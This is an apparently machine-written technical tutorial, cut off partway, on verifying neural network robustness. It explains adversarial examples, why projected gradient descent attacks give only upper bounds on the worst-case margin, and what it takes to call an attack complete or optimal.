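# Verifying the robustness of neural networks by searching for adversarial examples: what a guarantee of finding the worst case requires

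## The robustness question and the two bounds on its answer

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a neural network get it wrong. The change can be too small for a person to notice. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in guarantees, traces the subject to two groups that worked separately. Biggio and colleagues showed that an adversary could evade support vector machines and neural networks by solving a minimisation problem. Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and gave such inputs their name. Adversarial examples are easy to compute but rarely occur by chance, so good results on ordinary test data, or on data with random noise added, are weak evidence that a network can withstand them.

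Robustness verification means determining whether any allowed change to a given input makes a network err. An attack searches for such a change. Finding one proves that the network is not robust at that input, but failing to find one proves robustness only if the search is guaranteed to find an adversarial example whenever one exists.

### The worst-case margin

A classifier maps an input x, such as the pixel values of an image, to one number per class, the class score, and its prediction is the class with the highest score. For an input whose correct class is y, the margin is

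m(x) = (score of class y) − (highest score of any other class).

A positive margin means a correct prediction. A margin of zero or below counts as an error.

The perturbation set S contains all the changed inputs the adversary may present. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made choosing this set the first step of any claim about robustness. The most common choice for images lets every pixel change by at most some radius ε. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a radius of 8/255 is eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Other sets limit the Euclidean length of the change, or the sum of the absolute changes. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, point out that for an input with only two coordinates, the three sets are a square, a disc and a diamond. Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Dual Approach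 to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, also treat sets in which the adversary may change at most k coordinates. A proof of robustness covers only the chosen set, so a network that withstands every change of up to 8/255 per pixel may still fail on a photograph turned by a few degrees.

The worst-case margin m* is the smallest value of m(x′) over all x′ in S. The network is robust at x exactly when m* is positive. Li and colleagues pose a separate problem for each wrong class, minimising the correct class's lead over that class. With ten classes there are nine minimisations, and the smallest of the nine minimums is m*.

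### A network small enough to check by hand

Much of the theory concerns networks that alternate layers of rectified linear units (ReLUs) with linear maps (weighted sums plus constants). A ReLU computes relu(z) = max(z, 0), so it has two phases, active (slope 1) when its input is positive and inactive (slope 0) when its input is negative. The input space divides into regions within which every unit stays in one phase and the whole network is a single linear function. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, call a unit stable if it provably stays in one phase over the whole perturbation set, and unstable otherwise. In their experiments, the running time of exact verification followed the number of unstable units much more closely than the total number of units.

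The running example has two ReLU units, both unstable. Its input is one number x in [−1, 1], which one can picture as a clean input at 0 that the adversary may shift by up to 1 in either direction. There are two classes. The correct one has the constant score 1, and the other has the score 0.6 relu(x) + c relu(−x − 0.5), where c is a fixed positive weight. The margin is therefore

m(x) = 1 − 0.6 relu(x) − c relu(−x − 0.5).

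From −1 to −0.5, the margin rises to 1 with slope c. From −0.5 to 0, neither unit is active and the margin stays at 1. From 0 to 1, it falls to 0.4 with slope −0.6. The minimum must therefore be at one end of the interval, either m(−1) = 1 − 0.5c or m(1) = 0.4.

With c = 3, the worst-case margin is −0.5, at the left end, so the network is not robust. With c = 1, the margin at the left end is 0.5, but the worst case is 0.4, at x = 1, so the network is robust.

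### A bound from each side

No allowed input has a margin below m*, because m* is the smallest margin there is. Any attack, however crude, thus produces an upper bound on m*: the lowest margin it came across. A certificate works from the other side. It is a number L together with a proof that no allowed input has a margin below L. The two fit together as

L ≤ m* ≤ m(best input found).

If the attack's best margin is zero or negative, the network is not robust, and anyone can confirm this by running the network once on the input found. If L is positive, the network is robust, and no present or future attack can succeed inside S. If L is at most zero and the attack's best margin is positive, the two bounds don't settle whether the network is robust. It may be robust but L is too loose to prove it, or the attack may have missed an adversarial example that exists.

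The running example with c = 1 shows that a certificate can be correct but too loose to be useful. On [−1, 1] the first unit outputs at most 1 and the second at most 0.5, so the margin is at least 1 − 0.6 − 0.5 = −0.1. Because this bound is negative, it doesn't prove robustness, even though the true minimum is 0.4. The calculation uses both units' maxima at once, but no input produces both. Most certificates come from a relaxation, an easier problem that allows impossible combinations like this one.

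Dvijotham and colleagues warn about the opposite failure, in which an attack stops far from the optimum and its user concludes that the model is robust. Li and colleagues state that attacks overestimate robustness while verification underestimates it, and that an attack that never missed an adversarial example would be a complete verifier.

Sign conventions vary between papers, but this changes only the direction of the inequalities. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, 2026) maximises the lead of the wrong class, so a robust input has a negative worst case and a certificate is an upper bound. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) uses the training loss, which is high where the network does badly, so there too the attack gives the lower bound and the certificate gives the upper bound.

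### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It computes the gradient, the direction in input space along which the margin changes fastest, takes a small step downhill, and returns to the perturbation set whenever a step has left it. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as an ascent on the loss and started it from many random points. In terms of the margin, with R restarts of T steps each and step size α:

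```
best ← x
repeat R times:
    z ← a random point of S
    repeat T times:
        z ← z − α · sign(gradient of m at z)
        z ← the point of S nearest to z
        if m(z) < m(best): best ← z
return best and m(best)
```

For a limit of ε per pixel, the projection in the second line of the inner loop simply moves each pixel outside its range back to the nearest edge. The line that keeps the best point is important because the last point visited need not be the best. Many existing programs return the last point anyway, according to *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of 102 attack implementations. The comparison also found five programming errors in attack code, so a network can look robust because of a bug in the attack.

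On the running example, suppose PGD starts at x = 0.3 with steps of 0.1. The slope there is −0.6, so PGD moves right, and after seven steps z reaches 1, where the margin is 0.4. The next step would go to 1.1, but the projection brings it back to 1, so the attack has converged. A start between −0.5 and 0 does not move, because the gradient there is zero. Only a start to the left of −0.5 leads to x = −1. A uniformly random start lands there one time in four, so with c = 3 ten restarts all miss the adversarial example about 6 percent of the time.

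From the same positive start, the attack visits the same points and computes the same gradients for c = 1 and c = 3, because the margin on the right half of the interval does not depend on c. Both runs return x = 1 with margin 0.4. This is the true minimum for c = 1, but for c = 3 the true minimum is −0.5, at the other end of the interval, where the network makes an error. No stopping rule or convergence test applied to the record of the run can therefore distinguish the two cases. Doing so requires information about the part of the set that the attack has not visited.

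### The smallest perturbation that causes an error

Robustness can also be measured by the distance d* from x to the nearest input with a margin of zero or below, rather than by the lowest margin within a fixed radius. The network is robust at radius ε exactly when d* is greater than ε. Cinà and colleagues divide gradient attacks accordingly into those that look for the worst error within a fixed budget and those that look for the smallest perturbation. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) uses only the second kind, because the distances they find give robust accuracy at every radius at once. As before, an attack gives an upper bound, since an adversarial example at distance d shows that d* is at most d, and a certified radius gives a lower bound.

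A larger radius only adds inputs to the perturbation set, so the worst-case margin can never rise as ε grows. This allows bisection, as both Tjeng and colleagues and Brau and colleagues note. Given a procedure that always answers correctly for any fixed radius, one can test a radius, keep the half of the range that must contain d*, and repeat. In the running example, with c = 3 and the clean input at 0, the lowest margin is 0.1 at radius 0.8, so the network is robust there, but −0.5 at radius 1. Ten further halvings locate d* to within 0.0002 of its true value, 5/6. Bisection is no longer reliable if PGD replaces the correct procedure. If every start is positive, PGD finds no error at radius 1, and the bisection wrongly records that radius as safe.

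### From one input to a test set

Published results mostly give shares of a test set. Attacked accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that survive a given attack. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which someone has a proof of robustness. True robust accuracy is the share for which the worst-case margin really is positive. The order follows from the definitions. An input with a proof is robust, and a robust input survives every attack, so

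certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ attacked accuracy.

All three require the correct label, which is not available in deployment. As Brau and colleagues stress, a certificate then shows only that the prediction is stable. A network that confidently misclassifies an image can have a valid certificate for its wrong answer.

Tjeng and colleagues found all three numbers for some small networks, because their verifier returned either an adversarial example or a proof that none existed for every test image. One of these networks classifies MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images, and the adversary may change each pixel by up to 0.3. The table compares it with two networks from Melis and colleagues for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. All figures are percentages.

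| Network and radius | Correct without attack | Attacked | True robust | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 (Tjeng and colleagues) | 88.60 | 77.30 | 74.21 | 64.97 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, trained for certification (Melis and colleagues) | 79.21 | 68.38 | unknown | 65.20 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, trained on attacks only (Melis and colleagues) | 73.55 | 41.99 | unknown | about 0 |

In the MNIST row, the certified figure comes from an earlier method. The exact verifier shows how far each bound was from the true value, which can't be worked out from the two outer columns alone. PGD missed an adversarial example on 309 of the 10,000 images, and the earlier method failed to certify 924 images that were robust.

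For the first CIFAR-10 network, the true figure lies in a window of about three percentage points, which is narrow enough for most purposes. The second network was trained adversarially, meaning that its training data included examples found by PGD. Its accuracy under attack is far higher than the accuracy that can be proved. Melis and colleagues infer the zero for provable accuracy from the first ten test images, none of which their verifier could prove robust within 1,000 seconds, so that figure reflects the limits of the verifier at least as much as the network.

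Combining methods can tighten both bounds. One valid certificate for an input is enough, whichever method produced it, so Maleki and Adibi first run a verifier that needs little compute, then use a more compute-intensive one on the remaining inputs. On one MNIST network, this raised certified accuracy from 22 percent with the second verifier alone to 36 percent, against an upper limit of 48 percent. For attacks, Scionis and colleagues keep the smallest perturbation that any attack in their collection found for each input. The result is still only an upper bound, and in their words a high robust accuracy may reflect "a strong defense or simply a weak attack".

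### Tokens, attention, pooling and fusion

Transformers, the networks behind current language models and many vision models, need a few more terms. A transformer represents its input as a sequence of tokens, each a vector that stands for a piece of a word or a patch of an image. The operation that lets tokens influence one another is attention, which *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) put into its now standard form. Learned linear maps turn every token into two vectors, a key k and a value v. A further vector, the query q, determines what to look for. The score of token j is the product of the query with its key, scaled by the square root of their common dimension d:

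s_j = (q · k_j) / √d.

This score belongs to a token and is separate from the class scores above. The softmax turns the scores into attention weights, a_j = exp(s_j) / Σ exp(s_l), which are positive and sum to one. The output is the weighted average Σ a_j v_j. With two tokens whose scores are 0 and 1.1, the weights are about 0.25 and 0.75, and the output lies about three quarters of the way from the first value to the second. The exponential makes the output a curved function of the input, so a network with attention is not piecewise linear.

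In self-attention, the queries come from the same sequence as the keys and values, while in cross-attention they come from a different one. The translation models described in *adaptNMT* (2024), for example, form queries from the sentence they are writing, and keys and values from the sentence they are translating. A transformer runs many such operations, called heads, in parallel. In *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, Ataei (2026) studies how far an adversary can push the output of a single head in a chosen direction. Bounding a head's output is a smaller task than bounding the margin of the network that contains it.

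A classifier must reduce its many tokens to one vector, a step called pooling. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) lists the simple options of mean pooling, which averages the tokens, and max pooling, which takes the largest entry in each coordinate. Attention pooling takes an average weighted by attention, often using a query that stays fixed after training. *ReLope* (2026) uses attention pooling in a small classifier that predicts whether a multimodal model will answer correctly. One learned query assigns a score to every text and image token, and the classifier receives the weighted sum. If the query is zero, all scores are equal and attention pooling reduces to mean pooling.

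That classifier also contains a fusion layer, which combines features from several sources. Here the sources are text and images; in a vehicle they might be camera and lidar. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) names CLIP, SigLIP and CoCa, three widely used vision-language models, as systems that fuse text and images through attentive pooling or cross-attention.

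Verification depends heavily on whether the adversary can change the query. The adversary cannot change a learned pooling vector, or a query computed from text alone if only the image can be altered. With such a fixed query, each score is a linear function of one token. In self-attention, changing the tokens also changes the query, so the score becomes a product of two quantities that both vary.

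## What it means to call an attack complete or optimal

An attack can tell the two versions of the running example apart only if it has a guarantee about the inputs it has not tried. Papers call attacks with such a guarantee complete, optimal or provable, but they do not all mean the same guarantee. The table below defines eight guarantees and applies each to the running example with c = 3. In this case, the worst-case margin is −0.5, at x = −1. The adversarial examples fill the interval from −1 to −5/6, and the one nearest to the clean input 0 is at distance 5/6.

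### Eight guarantees

| Guarantee | Condition | Running example, c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Every reported input lies in S and has a margin of zero or below | The attack may report −0.9 but not 1 |
| Complete | The attack reports an adversarial example if S contains one, and otherwise stops | It must report some point between −1 and −5/6 |
| Optimal | It returns an input whose margin is m* | It must return −1 |
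| Optimal within τ | It returns an input whose margin is at most m* + τ | With τ = 0.03, any point from −1 to −0.99 will do |
| Asymptotically complete | It would find an adversarial example if it ran forever | Uniform random draws, each with a 1 in 12 chance of success |
| Complete with probability 1 − α | It finds one with at least this probability in a fixed number of steps | 80 random draws, for α = 0.001 |
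| Approximation ratio ρ | It returns an adversarial example at most ρ times as far away as the nearest one | With ρ = 1.2, it may return −1 |
| Complete over a grid or list | It finds an adversarial example if one of the listed inputs is one | On the grid −0.75, −0.25, 0.25, 0.75 it finds nothing, correctly |

Making an attack sound takes little computation, because it only has to check that a candidate lies in the perturbation set and run the network on it once. Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*, rely on this in VERAPAK, a verifier that alternates attacks with attempted proofs. Its attacks can use any heuristic, because VERAPAK tests every candidate on the network itself. Without that test an attack can be unsound. In the running example with c = 1, the relaxation had a minimum of −0.1, but no input produces that value,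 so a program that reported an error because of it would be wrong.

An attack that is optimal for the margin is also complete, because the sign of m* determines whether an adversarial example exists. A complete attack need not be optimal. It may stop at x = −0.9, where the margin is −0.2, and on a robust network it need not return anything. An optimal attack also requires the margin to have a minimum. A continuous margin has one on a closed and bounded set, but Li and colleagues define their perturbation sets with a strict inequality, which excludes the boundary. On the interval without its endpoints, the margin in the running example gets arbitrarily close to −0.5 but never reaches it, so an attack can only be optimal within a tolerance.

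When an attack is optimal within a tolerance τ, the network is robust if the attack returns a margin above τ and not robust if the margin is zero or less. A margin between zero and τ leaves the question open. *Optimization and Abstraction* (2019), which describes a verifier called Charon, instead applies a tolerance to the definition of a counterexample. Charon searches a region for a counterexample with PGD, tries to prove the region safe, and splits it in two if neither succeeds. Because PGD may miss the minimum on even the smallest region, the splitting might never end. Charon therefore counts any input with a margin of at most δ, instead of at most zero, as a counterexample. It then always stops, provided that each split shrinks the region by some fixed factor and that the bounds tighten in proportion. It returns either a proof or a "δ-counterexample", which may be an input that the network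 classifies correctly, so it gives up some soundness as an attack in order to stop.

Global optimisation theory has a standard class, called asymptotically complete, for methods whose guarantees hold only in the limit. *Optimization Techniques in Quantum Information* (2025) restates the four classes from Neumaier's *Complete search in continuous global optimization and constraint satisfaction* (2004): incomplete, asymptotically complete, complete and rigorous. Methods in the last three classes reach a global minimum. Only complete and rigorous methods can confirm that they have reached one to within a tolerance, and only rigorous methods remain correct when the arithmetic is inexact.

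Random sampling can give a guarantee with a stated probability only if one knows a number p such that the adversarial examples, if there are any, fill at least a share p of the perturbation set. Then N independent draws all miss with probability at most (1 − p)^N. With p = 1/12, 80 draws bring this below 0.1 percent. But p is hard to know. Törn makes the same point in *Global Optimization* about searches that descend from random starts: without a lower bound on the size of the region that leads to the global minimum, there is no proper stopping rule, and the function values seen so far can't supply one. In high dimensions the share can be tiny. A CIFAR-10 colour image has 3,072 pixel values, and a box half as wide as the perturbation set in each of them fills about 10^−925 of the set's volume.

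An approximation ratio applies to distances rather than margins, because the worst-case margin can be zero or negative. Suppose an attack with ratio 1.2 returns an adversarial example at distance 1. No adversarial example can then be nearer than 1/1.2 = 5/6, so the attack has also certified a radius of 5/6. In general, if an attack with ratio ρ finds an adversarial example at distance d, it certifies the radius d/ρ. This is at least d*/ρ, where d* is the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Li and colleagues report a theorem that, unless P = NP (every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve), no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee a certified radius that is a constant fraction of the true one. A polynomial-time attack with a constant ratio would be such a verifier, so none can exist for networks in general unless P = NP.

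### Why "sound" and "complete" change places

A tool is sound if its positive answers are true, and complete if it gives the positive answer whenever that answer is true. For a verifier, the positive answer is "robust". An attack is a falsifier, a tool that looks for failures, so its positive answer is "not robust". Missing an adversarial example that exists therefore makes an attack incomplete, while a verifier that misses one and reports "robust" is unsound.

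| Mistake | Name in a verifier | Name in a falsifier |
|---|---|---|
| Answering "robust" although an adversarial example exists | unsound | incomplete |
| Answering "not robust" although none exists | incomplete | unsound |

PGD with a final check is a sound but incomplete falsifier, and the online guide *Soundness and Completeness* classifies adversarial attacks in general the same way. Treating a failed PGD run as proof of robustness means using PGD as an unsound verifier. A method based on a relaxation can be trusted when it certifies robustness, but it becomes an unsound falsifier if its failure to certify is taken as evidence of an adversarial example.

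Most tools can also answer "unknown", and definitions of completeness differ. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) calls a verifier complete if it predicts every true property to be true, which leaves open what it answers when a network isn't robust. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) requires a complete solver never to return "unknown" and to report only real violations, and it treats termination as a separate property. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) calls a tool sound if its counterexamples are genuine and its proofs valid, and complete if it produces one or the other in finite time. Under these last definitions, both terms keep the same meaning whether the tool is used to prove robustness or to find counterexamples. The word "complete" in a title is therefore not enough to tell which guarantee a tool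 has.

### A complete attack that stops is a verifier

The argument for this needs four premises.

1. The network and the perturbation set belong to the class for which the attack's guarantees hold.
2. If the set contains an adversarial example, the attack returns one.
3. The attack stops after finitely many steps, and its user can tell that it has finished rather than run out of time.
4. Every input it returns is a real adversarial example.

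By the third premise, such an attack finishes. If it returns an input, that input is adversarial by the fourth premise, so the network is not robust. If it returns nothing, the set contains no adversarial example, because by the second premise the attack would have returned one. An empty result therefore proves that the network is robust. This proof depends on the argument for the second premise, which has to cover every network in the class and not just those on which someone has tried the attack.

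The argument fails without the third premise. Until random sampling finds an adversarial example, it returns nothing, whether or not the network is robust. *Quantum Computing and Phase Transitions in Combinatorial Search* makes the same point about search in general. Methods that try one random modification after another run indefinitely when a problem has no solution, while backtracking methods record which choices remain and can establish that there is none. Limiting the search makes any attack stop, but then the second premise no longer holds. Davis and colleagues cap the number of candidate points in VERAPAK's attacks so that each attack returns in finite time. If an attack finds nothing, that does not establish that no adversarial example exists, and the search continues elsewhere.

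A complete verifier is also a complete attack if it returns an adversarial example whenever the network is not robust. Some definitions of a complete verifier, including that of Li and colleagues, require only a yes-or-no answer, but repeated checks can still recover an example when the number of possible inputs is finite. For example, suppose the inputs are 8-bit images in which each of 3,072 values may take 17 levels, and the verifier is complete for such images. If the network is not robust, one can halve the range of one value, check whether the network is robust on the first half, keep a half where it is not, and repeat until every value is fixed. Each value takes at most five checks, so finding an adversarial image takes at most 15,360 checks.

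Deciding robustness exactly is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so by the same equivalence, a complete attack on them can't run in polynomial time unless P = NP. An attack that is fast on every network can't satisfy all four premises.

Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *Contract And Conquer*, attack a target network that they can only query. They train a small surrogate network to copy the target's answers, attack the surrogate by following gradients, and try the result on the target. If the target still answers correctly, they add the point to the training data, shrink the search region to a box around it, and repeat. They prove that, under assumptions about the surrogate, this procedure finds an adversarial example within a fixed number of rounds. But a robust target has no adversarial examples, so the assumptions must fail at some round for any such target. One assumption is that the gradient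 attack on the surrogate succeeds. When a run fails, the user can't tell whether the target is robust or the surrogate attack was too weak.

The shrinking box can also exclude existing errors. In the running example with c = 3, suppose the surrogate is wrong at x = 1, where the target is correct, and each new box has half the radius of the previous one. The next candidate lies within 0.5 of x = 1, the one after within 0.25 of that candidate, and so on. All of them stay above 0, while every adversarial example lies below −5/6. The attack runs ten searches from different starting points at once, which makes such a miss less likely but does not rule it out. The theorem guarantees success only conditionally and does not make the attack complete in the sense used here.

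### Existence queries and minimum queries

Neumaier, in *Complete search for constrained global optimization*, uses a geometric example to distinguish questions about existence from questions about an extremum. The existence question is whether 13 balls of radius r can all touch one ball of radius R, which is impossible if the radii are equal. The extremum question is how small R can be for them all to touch it, and the answer is about 1.09r. In robustness, the existence question is whether any allowed input has a margin of zero or below, and the extremum question is what the value of m* or d* is.

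An answer to the minimum query also answers the existence query. Repeated existence queries can approximate the minimum by bisecting on the margin, just as on the radius. Subtracting a constant t from the correct class's score changes the query from "is any margin at most zero?" to "is any margin at most t?". A yes lowers the upper bound on m* to t, and a no raises the lower bound to t. In the running example with c = 1, the relaxation and PGD already place m* between −0.1 and 0.4. Nine queries reduce the width of this range to less than 0.001.

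In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used binary search to find the smallest distance at which an adversarial example exists. At each step they used Reluplex, a complete verifier for ReLU networks, to check whether there was an example within a given distance. They started from the distance that a gradient attack had reached and stopped when the remaining range was narrower than 0.001. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) calls this the ground truth attack and describes the last example it finds as provably the least distorted, though a less distorted one could still exist within the final range.

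The experiment used Reluplex to run 90 searches on a small MNIST network, from ten images to each of the nine wrong classes. With distance measured as the largest change to any pixel, 38 searches finished. In these, the gradient attack needed an average distance of 0.042, and the proved minimum averaged 0.038. The other 52 searches timed out, leaving only an upper bound on the minimum distance. Reluplex improved on the attack by an average of 12 percent in the finished searches and 6 percent over all 90. The 6 percent is a lower bound, because for searches that timed out, the average includes only the improvement found before the timeout. The lower average therefore doesn't show that the attack did better on the harder cases.

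### Where the lower bound comes from

An attack's best input x̂ is optimal if no allowed input has a margin below m(x̂). Calling x̂ optimal therefore asserts a lower bound on the margin, a certificate with L = m(x̂), even if the bound isn't stated. To show that x̂ is within τ of optimal, a certificate with L = m(x̂) − τ is enough.

Sometimes the bound follows from a theorem about the network. Suppose there are two classes, the margin is linear, m(x) = w · x + b, and each coordinate can change by at most ε. Changing coordinate i can lower the margin by at most ε|w_i|, and moving every coordinate by ε against the sign of its weight achieves all these reductions together. The worst-case margin is therefore m(x) − ε Σ|w_i|, and one pass over the weights finds an input that attains it. This argument fails for a network with even one hidden ReLU layer, because the weights that apply at x may not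 apply elsewhere in the set.

Even for linear classifiers, a claim that an attack is optimal needs checking. *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (2026) gives two formulas for the smallest Euclidean change that makes a linear classifier, applied to a layer of human-readable concepts inside a larger network, choose a target class. One formula moves straight towards the boundary between the target and the true class, and is optimal for that comparison. The other is meant to put the target ahead of every other class at once. It uses a pseudoinverse, which gives the shortest change that meets every condition with equality, although the conditions are inequalities. Suppose the true class leads the target by 1, a third class trails the target by 5, and the two comparisons depend on perpendicular directions of unit length. A change of length 1 is enough, ignoring the small safety margin that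 the paper adds. The pseudoinverse also raises the third class until it is level with the target, which makes the change √26 long, about 5.1. With the margin added, the target wins, but the change is about five times longer than necessary.

When no formula applies, a bounding procedure can supply the certificate. In the running example with c = 1, PGD found a margin of 0.4, but the relaxation gave a lower bound of only −0.1. Splitting the interval at 0 tightens this bound. On the right half, the second unit is always inactive, so the margin is at least 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. On the left half, the first unit is inactive, so the margin is at least 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The margin is therefore at least 0.4 on the whole interval, which proves that the point PGD had already found, x = 1, is optimal.

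The remaining way to get a lower bound is for the attack to evaluate every allowed input. The lowest margin it finds is then m* by definition.

### Sampling, a single bad point, and enumeration

If some small ball around an adversarial example contains only adversarial examples, uniform random sampling will eventually land in it with probability one. Serré, Kalogeratos and Vayatis (2025), in *A Unifying Framework for Global Optimization*, used the proof assistant Lean to check the more general result that a random search approaches the optimum of every Lipschitz function (one whose rate of change is bounded) if and only if its samples come arbitrarily close to every point of the space. They also proved that a search behaves identically on two functions for as long as it stays where the functions agree. PGD's identical runs for c = 1 and c = 3 are an example.

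*Global optimization requires global information* (Baritompa and Stephens, 1996) showed that a deterministic search without global information must sample a dense set to find the optimum, even if it can run forever, and that adding randomness does not help. *Uncomputability of Global Optima for Nonconvex Functions in the Oracle Model* (2024) goes further and shows that an algorithm that can learn about a non-convex continuous function only by querying it cannot, in general, compute the minimum or a near-minimiser. These theorems do not rule out exact verification, because a verifier can read the network's weights. The weights of a ReLU network provide global information because they describe a function with a finite number of linear pieces.

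A harder case for sampling is a network whose margin is |x − 0.3| on [−1, 1], which two ReLU units can compute because |x − 0.3| = relu(x − 0.3) + relu(0.3 − x). The margin is positive everywhere except at x = 0.3, where it is zero and counts as an error, so the network isn't robust. A uniform random draw lands on 0.3 with probability zero, so sampling misses the error with probability one however long it runs. The lowest margin found still approaches m* = 0, so an attack can be optimal in the limit and never find an adversarial example.

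Repeated halving does little better here. No proof ever succeeds for the part containing 0.3, because its minimum is zero. The cuts fall only at fractions whose denominators are powers of two, such as 1/4 and 5/16, so they never land on 0.3. Davis and colleagues warn of this loop, in which a verifier keeps returning "unknown" for a region on a decision boundary and a naive algorithm keeps subdividing it. Charon ends the loop with a tolerance that lets it accept a nearby point such as 0.3001. A method that instead splits where a ReLU changes phase cuts exactly at 0.3 and finds the error.

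Enumeration avoids these problems when there are finitely many possible inputs, as with 8-bit images. At a radius of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels, fewer if it starts near black or full brightness. There are therefore about 17^3072 images to check, or 10^3780. A machine checking 10^18 images a second for more than twice the age of the universe would check about 10^36 of them. Even at the smallest possible radius, 1/255, there are about 10^1466 images.

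Other perturbation sets are small enough to check every image. If the adversary may change only one of the 3,072 values, but to any level, there are 3,072 × 255 = 783,360 changed images. At 10,000 images a second, checking them all takes 78 seconds and is a complete and optimal attack on any network. With two values there are about 3 × 10^11 images, and the same machine needs almost a year. The guarantee covers only the images checked, not the real-valued inputs between them, whereas a certificate for the whole continuous box covers those inputs and every 8-bit image inside the box.

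### What a claim has to state

Anyone who calls an attack complete or optimal has to specify six things before others can check the claim.

- The network class. The formula for linear classifiers, the ReLU networks that Reluplex accepts and the unrestricted networks of enumeration are three very different scopes. Attention falls outside the first two.
- The perturbation set, including whether its inputs are real numbers or 8-bit levels. Reluplex originally handled only limits per pixel. Carlini and colleagues extended it to the sum of absolute changes by writing |x| as relu(2x) − x, which adds a ReLU for each of the 784 input values. On the undefended network, only 6 of the 90 searches then finished.
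- The objective. Finding any error, the lowest margin and the nearest error are separate tasks. A minimum distance to one chosen wrong class is also not the distance to the nearest error, which is the smallest over all wrong classes.
- The tolerance, whether it applies to the margin or the distance, and whether an input that falls inside it counts as an adversarial example.
- The stopping rule. A search may end with a proof, a find or an exhausted budget, and the number of inputs left undecided belongs in the result.
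- The arithmetic. No binary floating-point number equals 3/10, so over the real numbers the network with margin |x − 0.3| errs at an input that an ordinary program can't even represent. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, found that the first version of the field's standard query language gave users no way to specify which numeric types a verifier should assume. Their new version makes every query declare them.

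## Why gradient attacks carry no guarantee of the worst case

In the running example, PGD can stop at x = 1 whether or not there is an adversarial example at the other end of the interval. It is still one of the most common ways to measure robustness, and Mądry and colleagues gave a reason to trust it. In their experiments, PGD seemed to find errors about as bad as any that a gradient-based attack could find.

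### The argument that PGD is the strongest gradient attack

Mądry and colleagues used the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct class. The loss is high where the network does badly, so their attack searches for its maximum over the perturbation set. For a neural network, the loss can have many local maxima, and one of them can be far higher than the rest.

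"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" tested how much the maxima differ by running PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 until the loss levelled off, on both normally and adversarially trained networks. For each image and network, the final losses clustered closely, with no outliers. But the maxima were about as far apart as random points of the perturbation set, and the directions from the image to them were nearly at right angles to each other.

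From this they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find significantly higher maxima than PGD. They called PGD a "complete" first-order adversary, where "first-order" means that it uses only first derivatives. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) lists it as the Complete First Order Adversary. "Complete" here means that PGD stands in for all other gradient attacks, not that it finds an adversarial example whenever one exists.

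The argument draws on three premises:

- Restarts of PGD reach similar losses.
- The maxima that PGD reaches are representative of all the maxima in the perturbation set.
- Other adversaries also rely on gradients.

When PGD reaches similar losses from different random starts, a network that withstands it is robust if the sampled maxima are representative. If we instead assume that adversaries use only gradients, the network may still have errors, but no adversary is likely to find them. Mądry and colleagues defend this weaker conclusion and compare it to cryptography, which protects against adversaries with limited computing power. They also state that their experiments don't rule out isolated maxima with a much higher loss.

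Their own results show that restarts agree only approximately. On their adversarially trained MNIST network, a single run of 40 steps left accuracy at 93.2 percent. Twenty restarts lowered this to 90.4 percent, and twenty restarts of 100 steps lowered it to 89.3 percent, breaking about 390 more of the 10,000 test images than the single run did. Inputs with similar losses can lie on opposite sides of a decision boundary. For example, margins of 0.02 and −0.02 are close, but only one of them is an error.

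### What restarts buy

In the running example with c = 3, a start chosen uniformly at random has a one in four chance of leading to the error at x = −1, so the chance that 25 restarts all miss it is less than 0.1 percent. But we can calculate this only because we know the whole function, which gives us the one in four rate.

We can make the error harder to reach by replacing the second unit with relu(−x − 1 + 2p) and its weight c with 0.75/p. Setting p = 1/4 gives the original network. For any smaller p, the margin at x = −1 is still −0.5, but only a fraction p of the starting points lead there. The table gives the probability that every restart misses the error.

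| Share p of starts that lead to the error | 10 restarts | 1,000 restarts | 100,000 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 6% | about 0 | about 0 |
| 1/1,000 | 99% | 37% | about 0 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 99.999% | 99.9% | 90% |

Restarts that miss return a margin of 0.4 or 1 in every row, so we can't infer p from their results. But if N independent restarts all miss, p is below about 3/N with 95 percent confidence. For 100,000 restarts, that limit is 0.003 percent of the perturbation set.

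In high dimensions, a region can be nearly as wide as the perturbation set and still fill a tiny fraction of its volume. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a box 98 percent as wide as the set in each pixel's dimension fills about one part in eight million of the set's volume. If only starts inside that box lead to the error, there is about a 99 percent chance that 100,000 restarts all miss it. Restarts are more likely to find a maximum when a larger volume of starting points leads to it, but the worst-case margin depends on the worst input, however few starts lead there. The experiment with 100,000 restarts is therefore weak evidence that the sampled maxima are representative.

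### Gradient masking

A defence can also make PGD fail without removing any errors. This can happen through gradient masking, where the network's gradients give an attack no useful direction. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence can cause gradient masking, and an attack on each.

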